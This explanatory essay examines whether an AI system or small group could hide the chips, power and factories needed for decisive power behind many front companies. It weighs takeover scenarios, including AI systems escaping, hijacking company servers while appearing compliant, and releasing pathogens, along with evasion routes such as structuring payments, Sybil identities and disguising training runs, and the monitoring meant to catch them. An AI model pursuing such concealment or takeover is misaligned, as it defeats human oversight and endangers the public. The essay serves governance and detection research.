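# Can the Physical Infrastructure for Decisive Power Be Hidden Behind Many Small Buyers?

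## What does it mean to hide physical resources behind many buyers?

A buyer can try to hide a large stock of equipment by spreading the purchases over many companies and people with no visible ties to one another, so that no seller, power utility or customs office sees the total. Smugglers already do this. The method also comes up in the debate on AI takeover, in which an AI system, or a small group of people directing one, would seize control of society. A takeover would require decisive power, meaning enough capability to impose one's will on the rest of humanity or to stop anyone from reversing one's control. Writers disagree about whether anyone could gather the chips, electricity, factories, robots and weapons for that without the rest of the world finding out.

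Suppose a controller wants 100,000 AI chips and sets up 400 companies in a dozen countries, each of which orders 250. One describes itself as a visual-effects studio, another as a regional cloud provider. Each is a front: a company or person that buys or holds something for a hidden controller. The directors may never have heard of one another. What ties the companies together is their beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls a company, whoever its papers name. (An AI system fits that definition badly, since it presumes a human being at the end of the chain.)

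Sellers of sensitive goods may have to run know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. Large orders are checked more closely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, cites a $120 million order for about 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, the manufacturer. A controller who keeps every order below such a level is structuring, a term from banking regulation for splitting a transaction into parts small enough to stay below a reporting threshold.

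Paperwork covers only the purchase of the chips, which then have to run somewhere. They have a physical footprint, meaning the observable effects of owning and running equipment, such as power use, heat, buildings, deliveries and staff. Because chips differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

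An H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt, counting its server, so *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a site with 10,000 of them at about 10 megawatts. If the chips in the example are H100s, they draw about 100 megawatts in one place, or 250 kilowatts at each of 400 places. The paper notes that a load of 100 kilowatts is within the range of mid-size commercial customers, which number in the millions. A load of 250 kilowatts is not far above that. Whether 400 small sites are as useful as one large one depends partly on decentralised training, which means training one AI model on computers in many places, linked by ordinary or long-distance networks.

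### The two arguments

The case that concealment fails can be set out like this:

1. Decisive power needs large physical resources.
2. Large physical resources leave records, however someone buys them.
3. Someone reads those records.
4. The readers respond in time.
5. Therefore nobody can gather decisive power by hiding the purchases.

Writers on limits to AI development each make part of the argument. A reader commenting on *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that training powerful AI will probably stay "highly resource intensive, observable and disruptable" for decades. The comment states most of the argument but gives no evidence for it. An article in War on the Rocks calls data centres and their power sources "visible physical infrastructure" and says an agreement could require their operators to hand over usage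 logs, provided someone has first identified the site, which a front is meant to prevent.

The claim about records has better support at the manufacturing end of the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. The chips come from the same few factories however many fronts the controller sets up, so splitting the orders doesn't change the count of chips produced.

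*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI. Among the goals of verification, it lists that no one should hold hidden data centres or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips", a description that fits the 400 companies fairly well. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually achieve this with monitoring devices on the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, but nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. The paper describes monitoring that governments could set up, but it doesn't show that anyone is reading the records today.

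Opponents of the argument have to deny only one of its four premises. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, casts doubt on nearly all of them in the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks the reader to assume that AI systems of roughly human ability are coordinating to overthrow humanity, then considers how they could avoid being shut down. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories.

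Karnofsky thinks a relatively modest amount of safe property could house a huge population of AI systems, which would then earn money, recruit people and design weapons. He assumes that one such system needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. An H100 performs roughly ten times that, so the 100,000 chips in the example could run about a million copies at full speed. His scenario allows for records, since human allies would rent the servers and buy the land, and the headquarters would officially be human property. To an outsider, the whole thing might look like some people running trading strategies. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be conclusive enough for a timely response. The world might see a group gathering resources and behaving badly without knowing how large the threat was, and by the time that was clear, governments might hesitate to attack.

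Karnofsky calls this part of his essay speculative, and he gives no figure for the property. The word "modest" also seems to me to fit only the first half of his story. The headquarters is later supposed to expand, build more factories and perhaps produce overwhelming amounts of military equipment, and the premise about size then applies again. He suggests alternatives, such as seizing control of other people's weapons or developing a pathogen, but those are different routes to power with different needs. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that he leaves out the likely geopolitical context and the messiness of the real world, though it describes this view as weakly held. That context could make hiding harder, because rival governments watch each other's purchases closely, or easier, because they distrust each other's warnings.

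Another commenter under Amodei's essay replies to the first and expects "lots of room to disguise distributed AIs". Neither gives a number. Much of the disagreement is between people thinking about the total and people thinking about a single small site, and both can be right about the one they have in mind.

One can also accept the size premise and still reject the conclusion, because an AI system might use resources that someone else has already bought. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms that loss of control over an AI system might take. In one, the system escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, money, energy and infrastructure. In the other, an institution such as a defence ministry gives the system access to its supply chains and budgets, and the system gradually goes beyond what anyone intended. This second scenario may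 involve enormous resources but no front companies, so monitoring purchases by unknown firms would miss it.

### Four things "standing out" can mean

People who say that a large build-up would stand out may have any of four events in mind. Someone may notice that the quantity of goods made, shipped or plugged in exceeds what the known owners account for. Someone may establish that separate purchases or sites belong to one controller (attribution). Someone may understand the purpose. And someone may respond before it is too late. The premise that "someone reads those records" does not distinguish between the first three, and I think this is the weakest point in the usual argument that concealment fails.

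Trade data can suggest that hardware is being smuggled without identifying the buyers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap of about $3.2 billion is consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. An analyst with no special access could find it by comparing the two countries' customs figures, but those figures don't show who bought the servers, how many buyers there were, or what they did with them. Even the discrepancy was noticed late, since Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the period it covers.

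The same reasoning applies to the world's stock of chips. A material balance compares what was produced with what can be located, and treats the difference as unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to a company that owns them (the unit is probably H100-equivalents). Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. They guess that about a million would still have no known owner after more research. The controller's 100,000 would be about a tenth of that remainder.

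This balance comes from public sources, and Nvidia's own sales records must be far more complete. But a seller that deals with a front has only the front's name on file. Rented chips make the problem worse, because Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company that owns them, not to the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI computing, own very little of what they use. A controller who rented through 400 accounts would not appear in the ownership figures.

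The four do not always come in order. With Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, the buyer's name was known from the start. According to reporting cited in Epoch AI's smuggling study, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 unexplained, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them were diverted to China. Even with a named buyer and a reported quantity, there is still no agreed account of where the missing chips went or who they were for.

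Buying in small quantities doesn't guarantee obscurity either. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, among other sources, to study how restricted Nvidia chips reach Chinese users. It found that universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, inside much larger contracts and through companies without credentials. That is too few chips to notice in a global tally. C4ADS could identify these buyers because public institutions leave procurement records, which private front companies usually don't.

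The buyer's purpose is even harder to discover than the common ownership. If an investigator did link the 400 companies, their owner could still be a trading firm guarding its strategy, a smuggler planning to resell the chips, or a government laboratory, and the chips would be the same in each case. Karnofsky's trading-firm cover story works because real trading firms rent large numbers of servers.

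Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what should follow. They do argue that, in the worst case, governments could halt the production of new AI chips, because so few plants make them. This would stop a hidden buyer from growing even if nobody knew who it was. It would also stop every other buyer from growing, so governments would probably want strong evidence first.

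Some of the relevant records are already examined, mostly for other reasons. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes monitoring modelled on anti-money-laundering rules to find rogue data centres and hidden training runs. The closest existing tool its author knows of is an expensive commercial database of data centres. Bollinger and colleagues report that no single institution combines network data, financial records and procurement records to look for an AI system outside human control.

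### Who is hiding

The hidden controller might be a state, a company, a criminal group or an AI system, and evidence about one only partly applies to another. A state can refuse overflights of its territory, and it may control the customs office and the power utility whose records would reveal the site. Baker and colleagues' verification proposals cover states under agreements that let inspectors in.

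The smuggling evidence concerns human middlemen and their customers, and it differs from the example of the 400 companies in two ways. First, selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so smugglers had to hide the chips for only part of their journey. Second, many of the customers were separate firms that took perhaps 200 or 300 chips at a time. This scatters the chips among many owners, whereas someone seeking decisive power has to regain control of them, or at least of their output. The cases are therefore good evidence that large quantities of goods pass through fronts, but much weaker evidence that one controller could accumulate and use those goods undetected.

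There is hardly any direct evidence about cases where the controller is an AI. Bollinger and colleagues exclude people who misuse AI and look only at systems acting outside human direction, and in June 2026 they had no confirmed incident to test their framework against. They expect attribution to work differently for AI systems, which lack the associates, communications and ideology that investigators usually use to trace a human network. Investigators could look at which laboratory built the system and where it ran, but this becomes less useful as the system acquires its own infrastructure. Bollinger and colleagues also think an AI system could acquire resources in hours where a human campaign takes weeks. That is plausible for cloud accounts, but shipments of servers would still take the usual time to clear customs.

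The law may affect how visible such a controller would be. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents, partly so that courts could monitor and confiscate the resources they acquire. It argues that without this form, capable agents with harmful goals would still want resources and would get them in less visible ways. The obvious ways are through human allies and front companies, though each additional ally is another person who might reveal the arrangement.

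## How much equipment and energy would decisive power require?

Whether decisive power needs large physical resources depends on how the controller seeks it. Writers on AI takeover describe roughly three routes. A controller might rely on influence, hacking and persuasion, which an AI system could carry out from a modest number of computers. It might acquire a few very destructive weapons. Or it might build an industrial and robotic base able to match a state's.

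Few of these writers state their requirements in megawatts or dollars, and converting them takes rough arithmetic. One yardstick is Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas that serves OpenAI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that it will perform 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, draw about a gigawatt, cost $32 billion and occupy a plot of 3.5 square kilometres. For smaller amounts of computing, the yardstick is a standard Nvidia rack, which holds 72 chips, takes up about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts.

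### Influence, hacking and persuasion

The lowest number, 2,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI computing), comes from a fictional scenario. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and part of it follows an imaginary AI system called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals its own eight-terabyte file from its developer and runs it on the 2,000 GPUs, which it gets through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from existing server farms. Over the next few months it poses as remote freelancers, befriends lonely people, swindles others, influences lobbyists and sabotages rival AI companies.

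Two thousand GPUs would fill about 28 racks and draw around 3 megawatts. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, they would cost roughly $100 million, a little less than the value of the chip order that triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia.

Even within the story, though, 2,000 chips are not enough to take over the world. They run a central copy of Sable that coordinates other copies running on paying customers' machines. Sable also developed its plans while its developer was running it on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes the book's premise that Sable "performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel". On that premise, Sable should be much less capable with a hundredth of the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these details as illustration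 and stand by only the ending, so the 2,000 figure mainly suggests how little hardware they think an escaped system would need to get started.

Estimates of the labour behind real cyberattacks also suggest that hacking needs little equipment. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems* reports that the most sophisticated hacking groups usually have tens to hundreds of skilled people working for months or years, and estimates that an attack takes 10,000 hours of labour or more. If an H100 can run ten human-level workers, as Karnofsky's figures imply, 10,000 hours of labour would take a single chip 1,000 hours and use about a megawatt-hour of electricity, as much as an average American home uses in six weeks. This conversion could be badly wrong because it relies on Karnofsky's guess at the cost of running such a system. But even if it understates the computing needed by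 a factor of a thousand, 2,000 chips could do the work in three weeks, apart from delays that more chips can't shorten, such as waiting for someone at the target to open a message.

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky considers a far larger workforce. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that its developer then runs it on the same computers. Dividing 10³⁰ by the 10¹⁴ operations per second that each copy needs gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million copies running for a year. He compares this with the world's working-age population; it would be 5 to 10 percent as large.

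It would also take about 30 million H100s, which would draw about 30 gigawatts. The newer chips at Abilene would need roughly half that power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Karnofsky was writing about the 2030s, when more computers should be available, and only some of the copies would have to run in his hidden headquarters. But his argument relies heavily on the number of copies, and that many would not fit in a small installation.

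Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more cautious about what such a workforce could achieve. Carlsmith thinks an AI system might hide behind a shell company or impersonate people. But its hacking skill would matter only relative to the defences of the time, and a system that beats the best individual workers may still lose to large organisations with good technology, including AI systems that remain on their side. He adds that science and manufacturing can require "quite noticeable" infrastructure. So the equipment for hacking and persuasion could fit in a small building, but it is unclear whether they would produce decisive power without larger infrastructure.

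### Destructive weapons

Sable's own plan does need more. Sable causes a pathogen to be released from a research institute, and a tenth of humanity dies within six months. Others own both the institute and the computers that the world then devotes to finding cures.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that weapons would kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he says his team looked for ways an AI system could cause human extinction and found all of them immensely difficult. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still judged pathogens a plausible extinction threat, though communities that isolate themselves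 would be the main obstacle. It also concluded that a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

These cases differ enormously in scale. The warheads already exist, in the arsenals of nine countries, so an AI system would have to seize control of them, and its purchases would matter little. A few hundred megatons of gas is less than the world's yearly output of plastic, but making that much in secret would mean hiding a whole branch of the chemical industry. Vermeer gives no size for the equipment needed to make biological weapons, but a laboratory uses little electricity compared with a large data centre, and nobody would find it by looking for unusually large purchases. If a biological weapon can confer decisive power, the premise that decisive power needs large physical resources is false.

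Vermeer's test was extinction, which is stricter than decisive power. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone at once. Once in control, it could use simple means, as past genocides show, and take as long as it liked. This is a fair objection to Vermeer's doubts that an attempt at extinction would succeed, but it assumes the AI already has control, and the resources are needed to gain that control.

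### Why destroying takes less than ruling

A controller who can kill billions of people can't necessarily make the survivors obey, or keep the power stations running. Either ruling people or stopping them from interfering would count as decisive power, but a destructive weapon is much more useful for stopping people than for ruling them.

Karnofsky expects hesitation about attacking an AI headquarters, much as governments hesitate to attack many fairly small countries. Carlsmith adds that ordinary deterrence might not work against an AI system because it may have no "return address" for retaliation. A threat like this could protect a controller that owned very little equipment. But a threat works only if people know about it, so the controller would give up much of its secrecy. A deterrent also doesn't give a small country control of the world. And the threat is hard to believe if carrying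 it out would kill the people the controller depends on.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, guesses in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the present population of AI systems. Lee agrees. Cotra wants to forecast the milestone of "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep growing in number even if every human died.

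Lee points out that the jobs that still need people are scattered all over the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone at the mine. Much of the knowledge for running chip factories is also in the heads of their staff. He thinks that if those people vanished, restarting the factories might well take decades, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Vermeer's team likewise lists the ability to keep operating without humans among the things an AI system would need to cause extinction. Sable needs human workers until robots can replace them, so it uses its pathogen to choose who survives.

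The amount of equipment a controller needs therefore depends on whether it cares what happens afterwards. Someone willing to die with everyone else might need only a laboratory. To keep running, an AI system needs people working for it or machines that can do the same work. Human conquerors similarly need soldiers, officials and farmers.

This requirement will probably change as automation spreads. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 at under 10 percent. Cotra says that before AI is self-sufficient, the number of people an AI population needs may fall to thousands or hundreds, and then a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough. But an AI population with fewer people would need more machines,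 and Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies of some kind.

### An industrial base that could match a state

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Making 10 million a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, comparable to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000. They assume ordinary human managers and leave out the possibility of robots building robots.

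Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots built robots. He assumes AI that can do any human cognitive work at a competitive cost. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment each industry holds. Once robots replace workers, the economy can produce every input it needs, and Binder finds its maximum growth rate with a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann.

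Production would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half the output goes to consumption. Growth would be slower at first, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Overall production would take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation would take about four.

Binder ties this to military power. An automated economy could make weapons without workers and use them with few soldiers, and if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output. But a hidden controller that starts far behind a large state would not catch up quickly. A base with a thousandth of the state's capacity needs ten doublings to match it. At that rate, this takes ten years if the state's capacity doesn't grow, and the base never catches up if the state automates at the same pace.

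A year before its economy matched the state's, the controller would also have to hide an economy half the size of the state's. Epoch AI compares 30 gigawatts with the electricity that various countries generate, and its percentages imply average generation of about 33 gigawatts in Britain, 600 in the United States and 1,200 in China. Those totals include electricity for homes and offices, so they overstate what industry alone would use, but industry's share would still not be easy to hide.

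The following table converts the main computing and robot figures. An asterisk marks a conversion. The other numbers are estimates, except the GPU counts for Sable, which come from the story.

| Requirement | Equipment | Power | Space | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable's own computers | 2,000 GPUs | 3 megawatts* | 28 racks* | $100 million* |
| Sable's first test run | 200,000 GPUs | 280 megawatts* | 2,800 racks* | $9 billion* |
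| Karnofsky's 300 million copies, for a year | 30 million H100-equivalents* | 16 to 30 gigawatts* | 56 square kilometres of land* | $500 billion* |
| 10 million humanoid robots a year | 20 very large factories | not estimated | 10 square kilometres of floor | $300 billion a year for the robots* |

The last cost is based on a price of $30,000 per robot, which Binder chose for illustration. It excludes the mines, power stations and chip plants that a self-sufficient base would also need. Carlsmith notes that a single chip plant costs billions.

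Lee expects all this to go more slowly than Binder does. Six years ago he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still haven't. Humanoid robots would need good hands and would have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair. He thinks machines will do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest.

Binder answers that if humans must still handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can do that one, so production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. This works for a country, which has those workers, but a hidden controller would have to recruit them without revealing itself.

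Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that leads to small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Industry could then grow from almost nothing, and the base could be much smaller. Late in the Sable story, molecular factories double in number as often as once an hour. Lee concedes that enough clever AI systems would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built such a machine, so any figure for its floor space would be made up. With familiar kinds of factories and robots, a base that could match a large state would be far too big to pass for an ordinary business.

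### When the controller buys nothing

Other people may build and pay for everything the controller needs. Karnofsky expects this by default, because running AI systems is profitable. In his scenario, companies run huge numbers of them and gradually give them a part in business decisions, and perhaps control of vehicles, robots and military drones. The systems mostly behave well until they see a chance to act together. He thinks they might also exploit security holes to appear to be working for the company while using its servers as their headquarters.

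Enough computers for this are already running. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is several hundred times what Sable steals. On Karnofsky's assumptions, that much computing power could run 17 million human-level systems.

Armies and factories offer people a similar opportunity. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this dependence. A ruling group could then use the state's openly purchased weapons against the public. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might eventually operate in the open too, with some human support. He expects people to find it hard to refuse systems that can design vaccines or win wars, even if they suspect those systems of seeking power.

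In all these cases the resources are large and the records are accurate. Sales records and utility bills identify the legitimate owner, and a material balance shows no discrepancy because no chips are missing. But these records don't show whether the owner still controls the equipment. Epoch AI notes that the cooling systems of large data centres are visible in satellite images, but outsiders often don't know for certain who is using the computers inside.

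The no-purchase case is not evidence about whether someone could collect 100,000 chips through 400 front companies without discovery, because an AI system that takes over a company's servers doesn't need to buy any. The people best placed to notice such a takeover are those who run the equipment, since they can check what their own systems are doing.

If they do notice, they can switch the machines off, which is why the AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario seek a headquarters. An AI system that began on other people's hardware might then use its owner's money and some human allies to buy its own property and servers, but those purchases would leave records like anyone else's.

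## Why are money and online activity easier to split than machines?

The 400 front companies in the running example would need bank balances and online accounts as well as chips. Criminals split money and accounts every day, and their success is probably a large part of why people think enough small buyers can hide anything. Machines are harder to split. The table compares all three on five properties and adds rented cloud computing, which falls somewhere in between. The entries are rough judgements.

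| Property | Money | Online accounts | Rented computing | Chips and machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful piece | A cent | One account | One chip for an hour | One server; for some goods, a whole factory |
| Cost of another identity | A company and a bank account | Nothing, or the price of a phone number | An account, or a company if the provider checks | A company, plus somewhere to put the goods |
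| Cost of holding | None | Almost none | Rent by the hour | Power, cooling, space, repairs and loss of value |
| Speed | Seconds to days | Seconds | Minutes to days | Weeks to years |
| Loss on recombining | Fees | Little, though similar behaviour can link accounts | Heavy data traffic or slower work | Shipping, or heavy data traffic and slower work |

Money can be split and recombined with little loss. Once 400 companies have paid their balances into one account, the total buys as much as it did before, minus some fees, and keeping it in the bank costs nothing. The 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts when they run, which costs about $70 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A controller could leave them switched off in warehouses, where they would be much harder to notice, but they would do no work and would lose value every year. Factory equipment is even harder to split, because a chip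 plant can't make chips with only half its equipment.

### Cash thresholds and the crime of structuring

US banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals above $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The threshold dates from 1970. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000 (*Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties were still pressing FinCEN for an increase (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026).

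At about $30,000 a chip, each front needs $7.5 million to buy its 250 chips. Putting that much cash in a bank without triggering a report would take each front more than 750 deposits, or more than 300,000 across all 400 fronts.

Aggregation rules make splitting money harder by requiring banks to add related transactions together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so a depositor gains nothing by visiting ten of them. The bank must also add up cash transactions on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. But a bank that doesn't know two companies share an owner has no reason to add their deposits together, and it can't see deposits at other banks.

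Splitting the deposits to evade the reporting rules is itself a crime under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, whether the transactions are with one bank or several. A prosecutor has to prove the purpose of the splitting, but not that the money came from crime or what it was for. The same section covers cash payments to ordinary businesses, which would include a dealer in servers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The offence concerns money, so someone who splits an order for servers into 400 parts does not commit it, though the orders may break export-control law.

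A controller could avoid most of this by never using cash. When a front that calls itself a visual-effects studio sends $7.5 million to a supplier by bank transfer, the bank files no cash report, but it must keep a record, as it must for any transfer of $3,000 or more. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had planned to lower that threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers but withdrew the plan on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The bank must also file a suspicious activity report if the payment looks suspicious, but an ordinary purchase by an ordinary-looking company may not raise suspicion.

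### How much laundering do the authorities catch?

The best-known global estimate dates from 2011, when the UN Office on Drugs and Crime calculated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities had seized or frozen far less than 1 percent of it, probably around 0.2 percent. The percentage is uncertain because nobody can observe the total directly. It also leaves out any schemes that investigators discovered without recovering the money. Still, it would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for authorities to be stopping most laundering.

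In the US, banks and other firms filed about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to a letter from two members of Congress described by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter also cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that law enforcement accessed only 5.4 percent of cash reports. At that rate, investigators would open about 1.2 million of the 21.5 million cash reports filed in 2025.

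The United States has been building a system to record large cash transactions for more than 50 years, but investigators never look at most of the reports it produces. This gives some reason to doubt the premise that someone reads the records. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a report that nobody opens this year may still help in a later investigation, and a high threshold that produces fewer reports might lead to more reading but less detection.

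Money-laundering controls mainly target criminal proceeds, but the controller could be an AI system or a wealthy group that earned its money lawfully. It would then need to hide only who owned the companies.

### Who has to name the owner?

The Corporate Transparency Act, which the United States passed in 2021, would have made this harder by requiring most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted US companies under an interim rule, and on 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. FinCEN will also delete what US persons have already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

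States have challenged the rule in a federal court in Oregon, arguing that it exempts more than 99.9 percent of the companies the law was meant to cover, according to Singh (2026), in *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*. They also want the court to stop FinCEN from deleting the data. It is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun, and the exemptions stand while the case goes on, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). New York has its own ownership law, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) says it is narrower than the state first intended.

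Banks must still identify and verify a company's beneficial owners when it first opens an account. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, explains that since February 2026 banks have not had to repeat the check for each further account unless they have reason to doubt the earlier answers. A rule that FinCEN proposed in November would add this change to the regulations. It would also specify what banks must find out about each owner and confirm that they may ask for more, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

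If the 400 fronts were American, their owners' names would be in the files of perhaps dozens of banks but not in a central register. With such a register, an investigator who suspected one front could search for its owner's name and find the other 399, but only if the controller had reported truthfully. Someone prepared to set up 400 companies would probably also find people to pose as their owners.

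### False identities online

Creating an online account is cheaper than creating a company. An email address is free, and many sites ask for only a phone number. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur analysed how this affects networks of computers owned by strangers. As a precaution, such a network might store copies of a file on several machines, or accept the answer most machines give. Both fail if one participant secretly runs most of the machines, or runs one machine under many names. Douceur named this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

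The simplest defence is an authority that vouches for each identity, much as a state issues passports. Douceur asked whether a network could do without such an authority by testing each participant's resources. For example, the network could send every participant a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer fully occupied. A person with one computer and two names could not solve both puzzles in time.

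Douceur found two weaknesses in using puzzles to check that each participant is a separate computer. First, someone with ten times the resources of the weakest participant the network admits can pass for ten participants. Second, the network has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests them in turn, one computer can solve each puzzle as it arrives and use any number of names. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, a large network can practically always be attacked this way.

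Bitcoin, the digital currency launched in 2009, avoids the problem with proof-of-work. The computers that maintain its ledger compete to add the next block of transactions. To win, a computer must find a number that, when combined with the block and put through a scrambling function, gives a result below a set target. Anyone can check an answer in one step, but no known method of finding one is faster than guessing. A miner with 1 percent of the network's computing power therefore wins about 1 percent of the blocks, whether it uses one name or 400.

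Proof-of-work makes false identities useless without exposing them, because influence over the ledger depends on guesses per second, which require chips and electricity. Anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from the difficulty of the target and the rate at which blocks appear, but this estimate doesn't show how many people own the machines. A single owner with more than half of the power could rewrite recent transactions while appearing to be hundreds of unrelated miners.

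Using more fronts doesn't create more chips, just as using more false names in a proof-of-work system doesn't create more guesses. But most online activity doesn't require a physical resource. Social networks don't weight users' opinions by how much electricity they use, so a controller who wants influence can create many accounts with few resources.

### Renting computers through many accounts

A controller who rents chips from cloud companies can divide the rental among many customers, but this doesn't split up the machines. The chips stay in the provider's buildings, which draw the same power for one tenant as for 400. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the US Commerce Department, argues that this makes renting easier to police than ownership. A government that controls chip exports can decide where the chips first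 go, but it can't see how the buyer uses them or take them back. A cloud provider already measures each customer's use for billing and can cut the customer off at any time.

Providers also hold billing records and basic technical data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these are probably enough to show how much computing a customer has used and whether it was used to train a large model. Providers can't normally see the customer's code or data, so they couldn't confirm what a model was trained on.

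Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider three ways a developer could apply structuring to computing. It could train a model in stages, passing the partly trained model from one account to the next. It could train the model on many accounts at once, with the accounts exchanging updates. Or it could disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

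The method has two steps. The provider first measures the total number of operations in each job, the operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. It classifies a job as training if all three measures exceed set thresholds, and as potential training if any of them does. The suggested threshold for total operations is 10²⁴, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. Disguising a job doesn't help much at this step, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that training needs.

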